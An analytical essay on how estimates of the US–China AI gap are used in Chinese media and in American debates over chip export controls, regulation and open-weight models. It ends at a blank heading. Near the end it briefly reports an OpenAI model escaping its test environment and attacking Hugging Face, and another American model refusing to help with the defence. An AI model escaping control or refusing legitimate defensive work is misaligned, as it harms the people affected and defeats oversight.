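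| State television, January | Chinese | Models in the global first tier | Compute and chips |
| Cai, August | Both | Controls didn't stop China | Chips, data, talent, reliability, foreign trust |

Only Jiang's article fits the idea well. The other English texts mention weaknesses, and every Chinese one contains some pride.

The state television programme had a prouder tone than most of the English articles. On 25 January, a programme on CCTV's finance channel discussed why Chinese models were becoming a foundation for AI worldwide, as translated in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, said that Chinese models had gone from followers to the global first tier in two years. Wang Qian, who runs a robotics company, said that people used to ask him whether he should start it in America instead. He said nobody asked that any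 more, though China still trailed in computing power and semiconductors. Two weeks earlier, Zhou's colleague Lin Junyang had sounded far less confident at the AGI-Next summit. Both men were speaking to Chinese audiences, but Zhou was on a programme filled with Alibaba's customers, so expressing pride also helped advertise the company.

Shen and Dong's article shows a different contrast between its Chinese and English versions. The institute calls the Chinese version a translation, but that version praises China more and criticizes Washington more. It says China has the world's largest pool of AI engineers, while the English version says "one of the biggest". The Chinese version describes America's AI plan of July 2025 as tightening chip export controls to keep an absolute lead. The English version mentions American dominance but not the controls. Either *China Daily*'s editors toned the article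 down or the institute made it more forceful for readers in China.

The openings of seven more Chinese articles, published between December 2025 and August 2026, don't show a habit of warning either, and none begins with a figure for the gap. One is the article about Silicon Valley startups. *People's Daily* began another in July by calling smart manufacturing a calling card for Chinese modernisation. *Guangming Daily* started with the 611 generative AI services that had registered with the internet regulator. Xinhua began its preview of the Shanghai conference with Xi's long-standing attention to AI. The other three opened with quotations from Xi: one on self-reliance, one on winning the initiative in global technology competition, and one on making AI run both fast and steadily, which is a warning about safety rather than about falling behind.

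The statements of leaders and founders better fit the idea that China admits the gap at home and plays it down abroad. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to face up to the gap but didn't mention one to his international audience in Shanghai. CGTN left Liang Wenfeng's complaint about chip bans out of its English profile. *People's Daily* printed Ren Zhengfei's admission that Huawei's chips were a generation behind, while *China Daily*, which is aimed at foreigners, emphasised his optimism. But Xi's two texts also differed in purpose, since one gave orders to officials and the other was diplomacy.

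Fifteen articles and programmes and three pairs of statements are too few to establish how Chinese media behave in general, especially since they were not chosen at random. They do make it unlikely that Chinese media simply express pride to foreign audiences and give warnings to domestic ones. The October reports are the fairest comparison because all three outlets started from the same source. In those reports, Chinese readers got more of the bad news about business, while foreign readers got more of the bad news about technology.

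## How Americans use the same figures

The Chinese press gets many of its figures for the gap from American organisations, and Americans cite the same figures when they lobby their own government. They usually argue that the American lead is small, but they disagree about whether Washington should deny China chips or sell them. AI companies have cited the small lead when asking for lighter regulation, and some people want the government to back American open-weight models. A few think the United States should use whatever lead it has to develop AI more slowly.

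### Denying China chips

Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made American chip controls more important. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. He estimated that DeepSeek had nearly matched the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost.

Dario Amodei found the low cost of DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year as developers found ways to get the same results with less computing power. V3 was also weaker than the best American models, which he counted as another factor of two. A model that cost an eighth as much to train as an American one from a year earlier (4 × 2) would therefore have been on trend, and Amodei doubted that V3 was even that cheap.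 A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of his essay on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, a related model that the team behind the ARC-AGI test considered more important than R1.

Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of it to military use. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, and they might make a temporary lead permanent by using AI to build better AI. So he wanted Washington to enforce its export controls well, close the loopholes, and ban the H20 chip, which Nvidia could still sell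 to China at the time.

Amodei could have made this argument with a lag of two months or two years, because it depends on what he expected chips to make possible later. But his fourfold estimate allows a rough check on how chips relate to time. If a laboratory has 1/k of a rival's compute and uses the same methods, it should reach the rival's level after

t = log k / log 4 years

Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which by the formula implies a lag of 6 to 9.5 months. That is close to his own estimate, so a shortage of chips could explain most of the lag. The formula is much less accurate for late 2026. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which implies a lag of about 17 months, but the best Chinese models were only about three months behind. Rented foreign chips, distillation and clever design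 may account for the difference.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the opposite case the same month. It argued that Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less compute, so the controls might be speeding up China's progress while costing American companies sales. Amodei didn't think scarcity explained DeepSeek's inventions, because the company had only slightly fewer resources than its American rivals. By his own figures, though, the shortage was enough to put DeepSeek six months behind, so it may well have influenced what its engineers worked on.

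Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, gave a House committee a more mixed assessment that April (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He said that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more", a sensible estimate but a hard one to disprove. He thought the controls had slowed Chinese laboratories by making large amounts of compute harder to get, but might speed up China's chip industry in the long run. He also pointed out that Chinese companies have less money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the compute gap would therefore remain even if Washington dropped its controls. Chan recommended keeping the controls but putting most of the effort into American AI.

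### Selling China chips

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind American ones. He wanted American companies to sell chips widely because he thought countries that couldn't buy them would turn to Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, extended this argument to China itself the following month, saying that selling it some chips would get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

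This broke with earlier policy. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes a years-long bipartisan consensus that Washington had to restrict China's access to the best chips to keep the American lead. After Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, Republican Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block such exports. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Sacks opposed the bill, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

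The lead of three to six months that Sacks cites is also a good reason not to sell, because a few hundred thousand H200s could help Chinese laboratories erase it. Selling makes sense only if the buyers remain dependent, and Beijing is trying to prevent that dependence. It has restricted imports of both the H20 and the H200, and a boast about addiction makes those restrictions easier for Chinese officials to justify.

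Supporters and opponents of export controls can both use the market figures that Chan gave the committee. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of the market before 2023. Opponents can blame the controls for giving the market to Huawei. Supporters can point out that Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for much longer, and would probably have used some of its buying power to build one anyway. Chan added that Huawei's Ascend 950PR is more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, although Eric Xu had ruled that out. If Chan is right, Chinese developers can switch away from Nvidia while continuing to work much as they do now.

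Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected for a different reason. In ARI's *Senate NDAA includes US first AI chip sales provision*, he said that chips were scarce, so each one sold abroad was one that Americans couldn't use. He was supporting the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers first. His argument holds as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, but it applies as much to sales to Britain as to China.

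Nvidia's own case had become more cautious by the end of 2026. In a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology (Huang, 2026). He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. He gave no figure for the gap and left the choice of policy to the government. His position was consistent with selling China only older chips, and fewer of them.

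### Fewer rules and faster building

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan (OpenAI, 2025). Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". He gave no figure for the lead, and elsewhere in the submission he described DeepSeek's R1 as at best on a par with several American models.

OpenAI based a long list of requests on this. It wanted federal protection from state AI laws, and counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed that year. It also asked for help with data centres and power, and for the legal freedom to train on copyrighted material. It wanted the United States to drop its limits on how much compute friendly countries could buy, and to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips.

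OpenAI tied these requests to the gap by arguing that American companies must obey rules that Chinese ones can ignore. This is plausible for copyright but harder to judge for the state laws, because OpenAI didn't estimate how many months of delay they would cause, and a count of proposed bills is weak evidence when so many never pass. California's governor had vetoed one of its examples, SB 1047, in 2024. Chinese developers face their own rules, including registration with the internet regulator and limits on political content. OpenAI also called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, but Meinhardt and colleagues later found that it had succeeded with little or no direct state support.

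OpenAI would have benefited from most of these measures regardless of the size of the lead. That is a reason to ask for the missing estimate, though it doesn't make the measures bad policy.

The Trump administration published its plan, *Winning the AI Race*, on 23 July 2025. Officials had drawn on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). OpenAI got only part of what it wanted on state laws. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but not interfering with states' right to pass "prudent laws". Full protection would have needed an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledged in its submission.

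Others used the same moment to ask for public investment. Tim Fist, testifying to the House Science Committee in 2025, discussed whether DeepSeek had been a "Sputnik moment" and recommended action on research, energy and talent. That October, OpenAI told the White House that the US lead in AI depended on chips, data, talent and energy, and complained about state-by-state procedures for building power infrastructure.

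A lag of a few months is an odd basis for such projects, because a power line takes years to build and the lag will have changed many times by the time the line is finished. It is also unclear how much building more data centres would extend the American lead, if the United States currently has seven times as much compute as China and is about three months ahead. The case for building is stronger when it is based on what Americans could do with the compute, since that doesn't depend on where China stands.

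### Backing American open-weight models

The United States is behind China in open-weight models. Chan told the House committee that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. He used charts from the ATOM Project, which the researcher Nathan Lambert started in 2025 to campaign for American open models. Lambert wanted at least one American laboratory to work on open models with 10,000 or more advanced chips.

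Open models have had wide support. The Trump administration endorsed open-weight models in its action plan because they might become global standards. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wanted open models to keep developers in friendly countries building on American technology. Huang told the Senate that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate and let researchers examine AI for safety. He also has a commercial reason to like them, since customers who run their own models need their own chips.

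Chinese laboratories can also download open American models, as many did with Meta's Llama. A very good American open model could therefore win back developers in Brazil or Japan but also shorten China's lag. Anyone who wants both a long American lead and popular open models has to decide which matters more.

Open release also makes dangerous abilities harder to contain. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Defenders have that long to prepare after an ability first appears in a closed model, whose owner can block abusers, before it appears in one that anyone can run. If American companies released stronger open models, they would shorten this period further. But as long as Chinese companies keep releasing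 theirs, American restraint would lengthen it only a little.

### Official test results in politics

OpenAI suggested in its March 2025 submission that a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute could compare American AI with that of competitors and adversaries. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI that June, and the action plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models.

CAISI has usually stated the American lead early when presenting its results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from late 2025, placed Moonshot's model behind the leading American ones but also described growing depth in China's AI industry. In the second sentence of its May 2026 announcement on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI said the model was about eight months behind. That was a fair summary of the tests, but the figure was easy to repeat without the model's name, and people began using it as an estimate for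 China as a whole. A post on the programmers' forum Hacker News presented it as evidence that the gap was widening.

Lutnick went further in July, when he posted that a report on Kimi K3 showed it was behind America's leading models and that the United States continued to lead in frontier AI. UK AISI and CAISI had tested only the model's hacking abilities and had called the results preliminary. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Both of Lutnick's statements were true, but a hacking test is weak evidence for the second, especially as Chinese models were known to be weak at hacking.

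Lutnick's department runs CAISI and also licenses chip exports, so it measures the lead and decides on the sales that might reduce it. This could bias the results in either direction, because a large lead reflects well on the administration and makes chip sales look safe, while a small one would help officials who want more money or stricter controls. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro agrees with Epoch AI's index, so the tests themselves show little sign of bias. The political distortion came later, when people cited the results without naming the model or saying what was tested.

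### Washington after Kimi K3

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. Within days of the release, they were reading that the US lead was almost gone.

| Who | Lag after Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Chow, *South China Morning Post* | Weeks, for the first time |
| Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | China "has caught up" |
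| thezvi, newsletter writer | At least four months, probably six |
| Raschka's method | 95 days |
| Same method with Epoch AI's scores | 144 days |

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, based the estimate of a gap of weeks on new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, which owns the newspaper. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. He sounded less certain when he told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

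The figure of weeks probably comes from counting from June, when Claude Fable 5 replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best model only weeks before. The usual method counts from when American models first reached Kimi K3's level, which was well before June, so it gives a lag of three months or more.

Other Americans doubted the scores themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, called them exceptionally strong but saw a brittleness that suggested Moonshot had tuned the model for the tests. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark had an interest in the matter. The independent writer thezvi had similar doubts in *On Kimi K3*, and noted that Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, typically using far more text than its American rivals. He also thought a month of lag now mattered more than it used to because models were improving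 faster.

Chow reported that Washington faces three questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. A lag of weeks doesn't settle any of them. Someone who fears distillation could cite it to argue for restricting access to American models, and someone who wants foreign customers could cite it to argue for easier access.

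### The defence bill

Congress concentrated on chips instead. On 14 July, two days before Kimi K3 came out, Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) announced that he had put the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defence bill. Banks argued that the winner of an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party would determine "the future of global military superiority". *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks's office republished, reported that two more chip bills were heading for the same legislation by 15 July. The release of Kimi K3 therefore can't have prompted these efforts, though it may have helped to keep the bills in the legislation.

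*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two chipmakers had lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that Congress should pass the defence bill without measures that would harm the chip industry. On the other side of the debate, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about Trump's dealings with Xi on the eve of the two leaders' September meeting, according to *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026).

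A scandal seems to have helped the bills more than any estimate of the gap. In November the press reported that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates said this made chip legislation more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Huang told the Senate that he hadn't believed the woman was an agent and had never given her confidential information. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argued that Washington couldn't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

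On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval they needed to go into the final text, which House and Senate leaders expected to release within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

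| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block other advanced sales; limits on remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar rules |

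The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so the government could still license it case by case. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act, which would require foreign companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing. Congress had not yet passed the package, and none of the three bills deals with Chinese models.

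Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Scott signed off shortly before he opened a hearing with Huang, who said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang's statement is more direct support for tracking chips than a gap figure could be. Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to move a million. If he was right, tracking will affect the largest training projects less than the restrictions on sales and rentals will, but it could still matter to a laboratory as short of chips as DeepSeek.

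### Slowing down while ahead

Scott said in his opening statement that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted restraint at home as well as chip controls. She said "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", and that almost nobody in either party wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She didn't claim that the American lead made restraint safe.

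Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to stop and work on safety at the most dangerous moment, while a lead of a month or two would not. Amodei made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, saying that keeping chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

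If the American lead is about three months, as the public figures from December 2026 suggest, an American pause of that length would let Chinese laboratories catch up, provided they kept up their pace. The United States might lose more than three months of progress relative to China if Amodei was right in 2025 that AI will soon speed up its own development, because the leading country would then pull further ahead every month. Unreleased American models may make the real lead longer, but outsiders can't measure that lead and so can't plan around it.

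However, Chinese laboratories might not keep up their pace if they had nobody to follow, as Zhao Hejuan warned in 2024. If American companies stopped releasing better models for six months, Chinese companies would probably catch up with the last release and then find further progress harder. The United States could therefore slow down for somewhat longer than its measured lead. How much longer depends on how original Chinese research has become, which nobody can estimate well. Liang Wenfeng has been trying since at least 2024 to make DeepSeek less of a follower, and if he succeeds, the extra time will disappear.

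## Where Chinese and American reasoning match and differ

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for slowing down depends on a figure, because it needs an American lead of a year or two. Most other people who cite the gap, in either country, would recommend the same policy at any figure they are likely to hear. Their usual conclusions are these:

| | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | Make Chinese chips, spend public money, import what Washington allows in the meantime | Protect the lead with export controls, or sell older chips because the lead is safe |
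| Small gap | China's approach works, so continue it; Washington should drop its controls and cooperate | Tighten the controls, loosen the rules on American companies, build faster |

One test of whether a figure matters to an argument is whether a different figure would lead the speaker to recommend less effort. Amodei wanted tighter chip controls in January 2025, when he thought DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind. A year later Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked Congress for much the same thing. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) based his argument on a compute gap that he called large and growing. Neither man named a gap at which the controls could be lifted.

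Representative Brian Mast, who chaired the hearing, explained why no lead would be enough. Because AI helps to improve other AI, he said, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). The Chinese argument for self-reliance likewise does not depend on the size of the gap. Xi was already making it in 2016, and the five-year plan repeated it more strongly in March 2026, after the time lag had shrunk from more than a year to a few months.

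In cases like these, the estimated gap illustrates the policy but isn't evidence for it, so a new estimate shouldn't change anyone's mind about the policy. The policy may still be right, since the threat of being cut off from foreign chips is a good reason for China to make its own, whatever the size of the gap.

It isn't obvious that the gap should matter so little. In economists' simplest model of a contest, two rivals spend money to win a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort. If the leader gets a times as much out of every dollar, both rivals do best by spending

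V × a / (1 + a)²

When the two sides are level (a = 1), each spends a quarter of the prize's value. With an advantage of seven to one, roughly the American lead in compute, each spends about 11 percent. The leader doesn't need to try as hard, and the follower has less hope of winning. Someone who wants full effort whatever the gap therefore needs another reason, such as Mast's belief that leads compound, or the usefulness of AI at home. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes richer models that combine a nuclear arms race with a race for a patent.

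Huang Ping, who teaches public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, makes a rare Chinese argument for less effort. In a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he says that China is weak at original breakthroughs (going "from 0 to 1") and strong at improving and selling what already exists ("from 1 to 10"). Liang Wenfeng and Ren Zhengfei treat the same weakness as a reason for more original research. Huang thinks the state shouldn't spend disproportionately on such research and should create demand for AI through its own companies and departments. He would settle for rough parity with the United States.

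Huang blames the weakness on a Chinese tradition of valuing useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. Yet he also says the current stage of the competition began with DeepSeek's V2, which owed its low price to a new design. If the tradition didn't stop DeepSeek from inventing, it is a poor reason to give up on basic research. Huang doesn't put a figure on the gap either. He bases his argument on what China is behind in, which is a better guide to spending than how many months behind it is.

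### How far the mirror image goes

Chinese and American speakers agree most about how chips limit China's progress, though they want opposite things done about it. Liang told his investors that every other shortfall came from a shortage of compute, and Pottinger told Congress that a lack of advanced chips was the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States.

When Chinese executives say candidly that American controls hurt, they also give Washington a reason to keep the controls. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, said in an interview that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* uses the same interview to show how large an advantage compute gives the United States.

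American officials put figures on the gap, such as CAISI's eight months and David Sacks's three to six months, but China's top leaders don't. The figures in Chinese debates come from executives, scholars and journalists, who take many of them from American organisations. A new model can therefore make an American official's estimate look wrong, as Kimi K3 did, whereas Xi told the party to face up to the gap without giving a figure that could be disproved.

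The goals differ too, though less than people often say. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that Beijing has not concentrated the country's compute, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. The national data-centre network that planners were drafting in June 2026 could begin to change that, although training one large model across distant sites is harder and less efficient than training it in one place. The goal affects how much a lag matters, since three months could decide a race to AGI but would make little difference to a factory that is still installing last year's model.

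Some American officials also care more about adoption than about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. In China, the five-year plan mentions exploring paths to AGI, and several founders say they want to build it. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories mean something modest by the term, a system "smart enough to do human work". Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that the contrast between American frontier research and Chinese applications is too binary, and that the two approaches are converging. That seems right for companies, but the contrast is more accurate for the two governments.

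Chinese leaders officially reject the idea that one country must lose for the other to win. Xi said at the White House in September that there was more room for cooperation than competition, while Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Texts for Chinese readers can be harsher. Huang Ping recommends parity but writes that the winner may set the "underlying operational logic" of the world. According to Pottinger, in 2024 Xi himself called technology "the main battleground" of international competition. China also gains more than the United States from open trade in chips, so its leaders have a practical reason to object to zero-sum thinking.

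Limits on dissent in China make the two debates hard to compare. Pottinger, a former Trump official, told a congressional committee that Trump's decision on chip sales was "disastrous". A former Chinese official could hardly criticize Xi so openly. When the moderator at the AGI-Next summit asked about China's chances of taking the lead, Lin Junyang remarked that on such an occasion "you're not supposed to pour cold water over everything", in ChinaTalk's translation. Politeness may explain that remark as much as politics does. Still, the shortage of Chinese voices asking for less effort is weaker evidence of what Chinese experts believe than the same shortage would be in Washington.

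Huang's essay shows that there is some room to question Xi's position on AI. Five months after Xi called for an independent and controllable AI system, Huang warned against "technological nationalism" and the pursuit of full autonomy. He presented this as a question of what would work best.

### A Beijing panel in Congress

Pottinger testified on 14 January 2026, four days after the AGI-Next summit. He asked Congress to reverse the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and quoted Xi and three of the summit's speakers to show that "China is falling further behind America in computing power". His quotations were close to the wording in the Chinese sources, but Xi and the speakers were often talking about something else.

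| Speaker | As Pottinger used the words | What the speaker said |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Face up to the gap in core AI technologies | Face up to the gap, after naming weak points in basic theory as well as core technologies |
| Lin Junyang | At most a 20 percent chance of leading within five years, because of the compute gap | 20 percent in three to five years, citing compute, cautious investors and "many historical factors" |
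| Tang Jie | The gap might be widening | The gap might be widening, because most American models are closed |
| Yao Shunyu | The main bottleneck is production capacity | Production capacity and software are the main bottlenecks, but China's chances are "quite high" |

Only Lin compared the two countries' compute, and he didn't say the gap was growing. Tang did say a gap was widening, but he meant the one between models. Pottinger combined the two remarks into a claim that the compute gap was growing. He also left out Yao's optimism and Yao's view that willingness to take risks mattered more than chips.

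Pottinger treated an American, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, in the same way. Huang had said that China was nanoseconds behind "in AI". Pottinger quoted the remark, but the myth he listed was that "China's Chip Industry" was only nanoseconds behind. Huang's claim exaggerated how close Chinese models were in late 2025, but the same claim about chips would have been absurd.

Pottinger's conclusion about compute may still be correct. He had better evidence for it than the quotations: an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The quotations made his case more dramatic, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn China AI chip access risks security edge* repeated one of them, "face up to the gap", to Indian readers as an admission by Chinese leaders.

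An unnamed analyst had told Semafor that the summit's speakers were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy H200s. Pottinger used the same speeches to argue that Washington shouldn't sell any. The two uses are compatible, since a chip shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to buy and Washington a reason to refuse. The campaign against the sales began before Pottinger's testimony, as Mast had already introduced a bill to restrict them. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) describes other witnesses and lawmakers making similar demands.

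In April 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, quoted Liang Wenfeng as saying that DeepSeek's problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips", according to the South China Morning Post. This fairly paraphrased what Liang had said in July 2024, but the claim about funding was becoming outdated. In May 2026, Liang was answering investors' questions about a round that would raise about 50 billion yuan.

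American remarks also have consequences in Beijing. On 15 July 2025, Howard Lutnick told CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He said the chips on offer were only America's fourth best. Three Chinese agencies then discouraged companies from buying the H20, reportedly because they found the remarks "insulting", according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, which cites the Financial Times.

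In this case the quotation was accurate. Lutnick had described a policy of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a word that recalls the opium trade. His remark probably sped up the measure more than it caused it. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for years.

Pottinger later called Lutnick's idea another myth in his testimony. He answered it by quoting Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had told state media that China would import Nvidia chips only "to catch up better". The statement fits Beijing's policy. But Pottinger called the association authoritative because its charter professes loyalty to Xi Jinping Thought, which is evidence of its loyalty but not of its authority.

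### Race talk and the security dilemma

Scholars worried about this kind of talk before anyone measured the gap in months. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of saying that one is under way. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might grow. The distinction matters here because even a wrong estimate of the gap can do harm if enough people act on it.

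Transformer gives two examples from about that time, neither of which relied on a measurement of the gap between the two countries. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

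Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for global dominance largely a fiction (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. His point about companies is less accurate now that the best Chinese models are about three months behind, but his point about governments has held up better. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in October, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that Washington should avoid provoking it into doing so.

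They are describing a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to make itself safer makes another feel less safe, and the second country responds in kind. If China makes its own chips, for example, Washington can't cut off its supply and so loses its strongest means of pressure. An American official may therefore object to Chinese chip factories even without suspecting an aggressive motive. American export controls, in turn, strengthen the Chinese case for the factories.

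The idea explains less if one side intends harm. Pottinger believes that China would use H200s for nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous drones, and that its civilian and military technology can't be separated. Estimates of the gap can't settle whether he is right about how Beijing would use the chips, but if he is, China would exploit American restraint instead of returning it.

Uncertainty about the gap is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that rivals who can't measure AI well are likely to disagree about the balance of power, so both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. American estimates of the lag after Kimi K3 ranged from zero to about six months, even though anyone could test the model.

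### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a first strike. They called for an urgent effort to build more American missiles. In 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, all at one site, compared with about 40 American ones. Officials had sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy, and they kept the true numbers secret for years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) retells the story as a warning against alarm over an "AI gap" with China. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists the AI gap alongside hypersonic missiles and cobalt.

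The comparison is a reminder that people can keep believing a frightening estimate after the evidence no longer supports it. The Bulletin also cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warned that a country can easily fake progress in AI and that its rivals may then spend heavily to match it. Jack Clark's suspicion that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 for the tests is a milder version of the same worry.

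But in the missile gap, Americans were wrong about who was ahead. Those who cite the AI gap usually say, correctly, that the United States leads, and they disagree about how far. The comparison fits China even less well, because China is short of compute by every published estimate.

Missiles are also easier to count than AI, which "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Intelligence gathering ended the argument about missiles, but no photograph could end the one about models, because it can't show what an unreleased model can do. Compute falls somewhere in between. Satellite pictures helped Cottier and Bye estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site.

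Another hundred missiles also add little once a country is sure it can strike back, and having missiles doesn't help it design better ones. AI already helps to build better AI, so Mast's argument that a lead keeps growing is stronger for AI today than it would have been for missiles in 1960.

Many American companies also use Chinese models, whereas they never depended on Soviet missiles. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Graylin and colleagues recount that when an American model refused to help with the defence, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu.

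### The lag and AI safety in China

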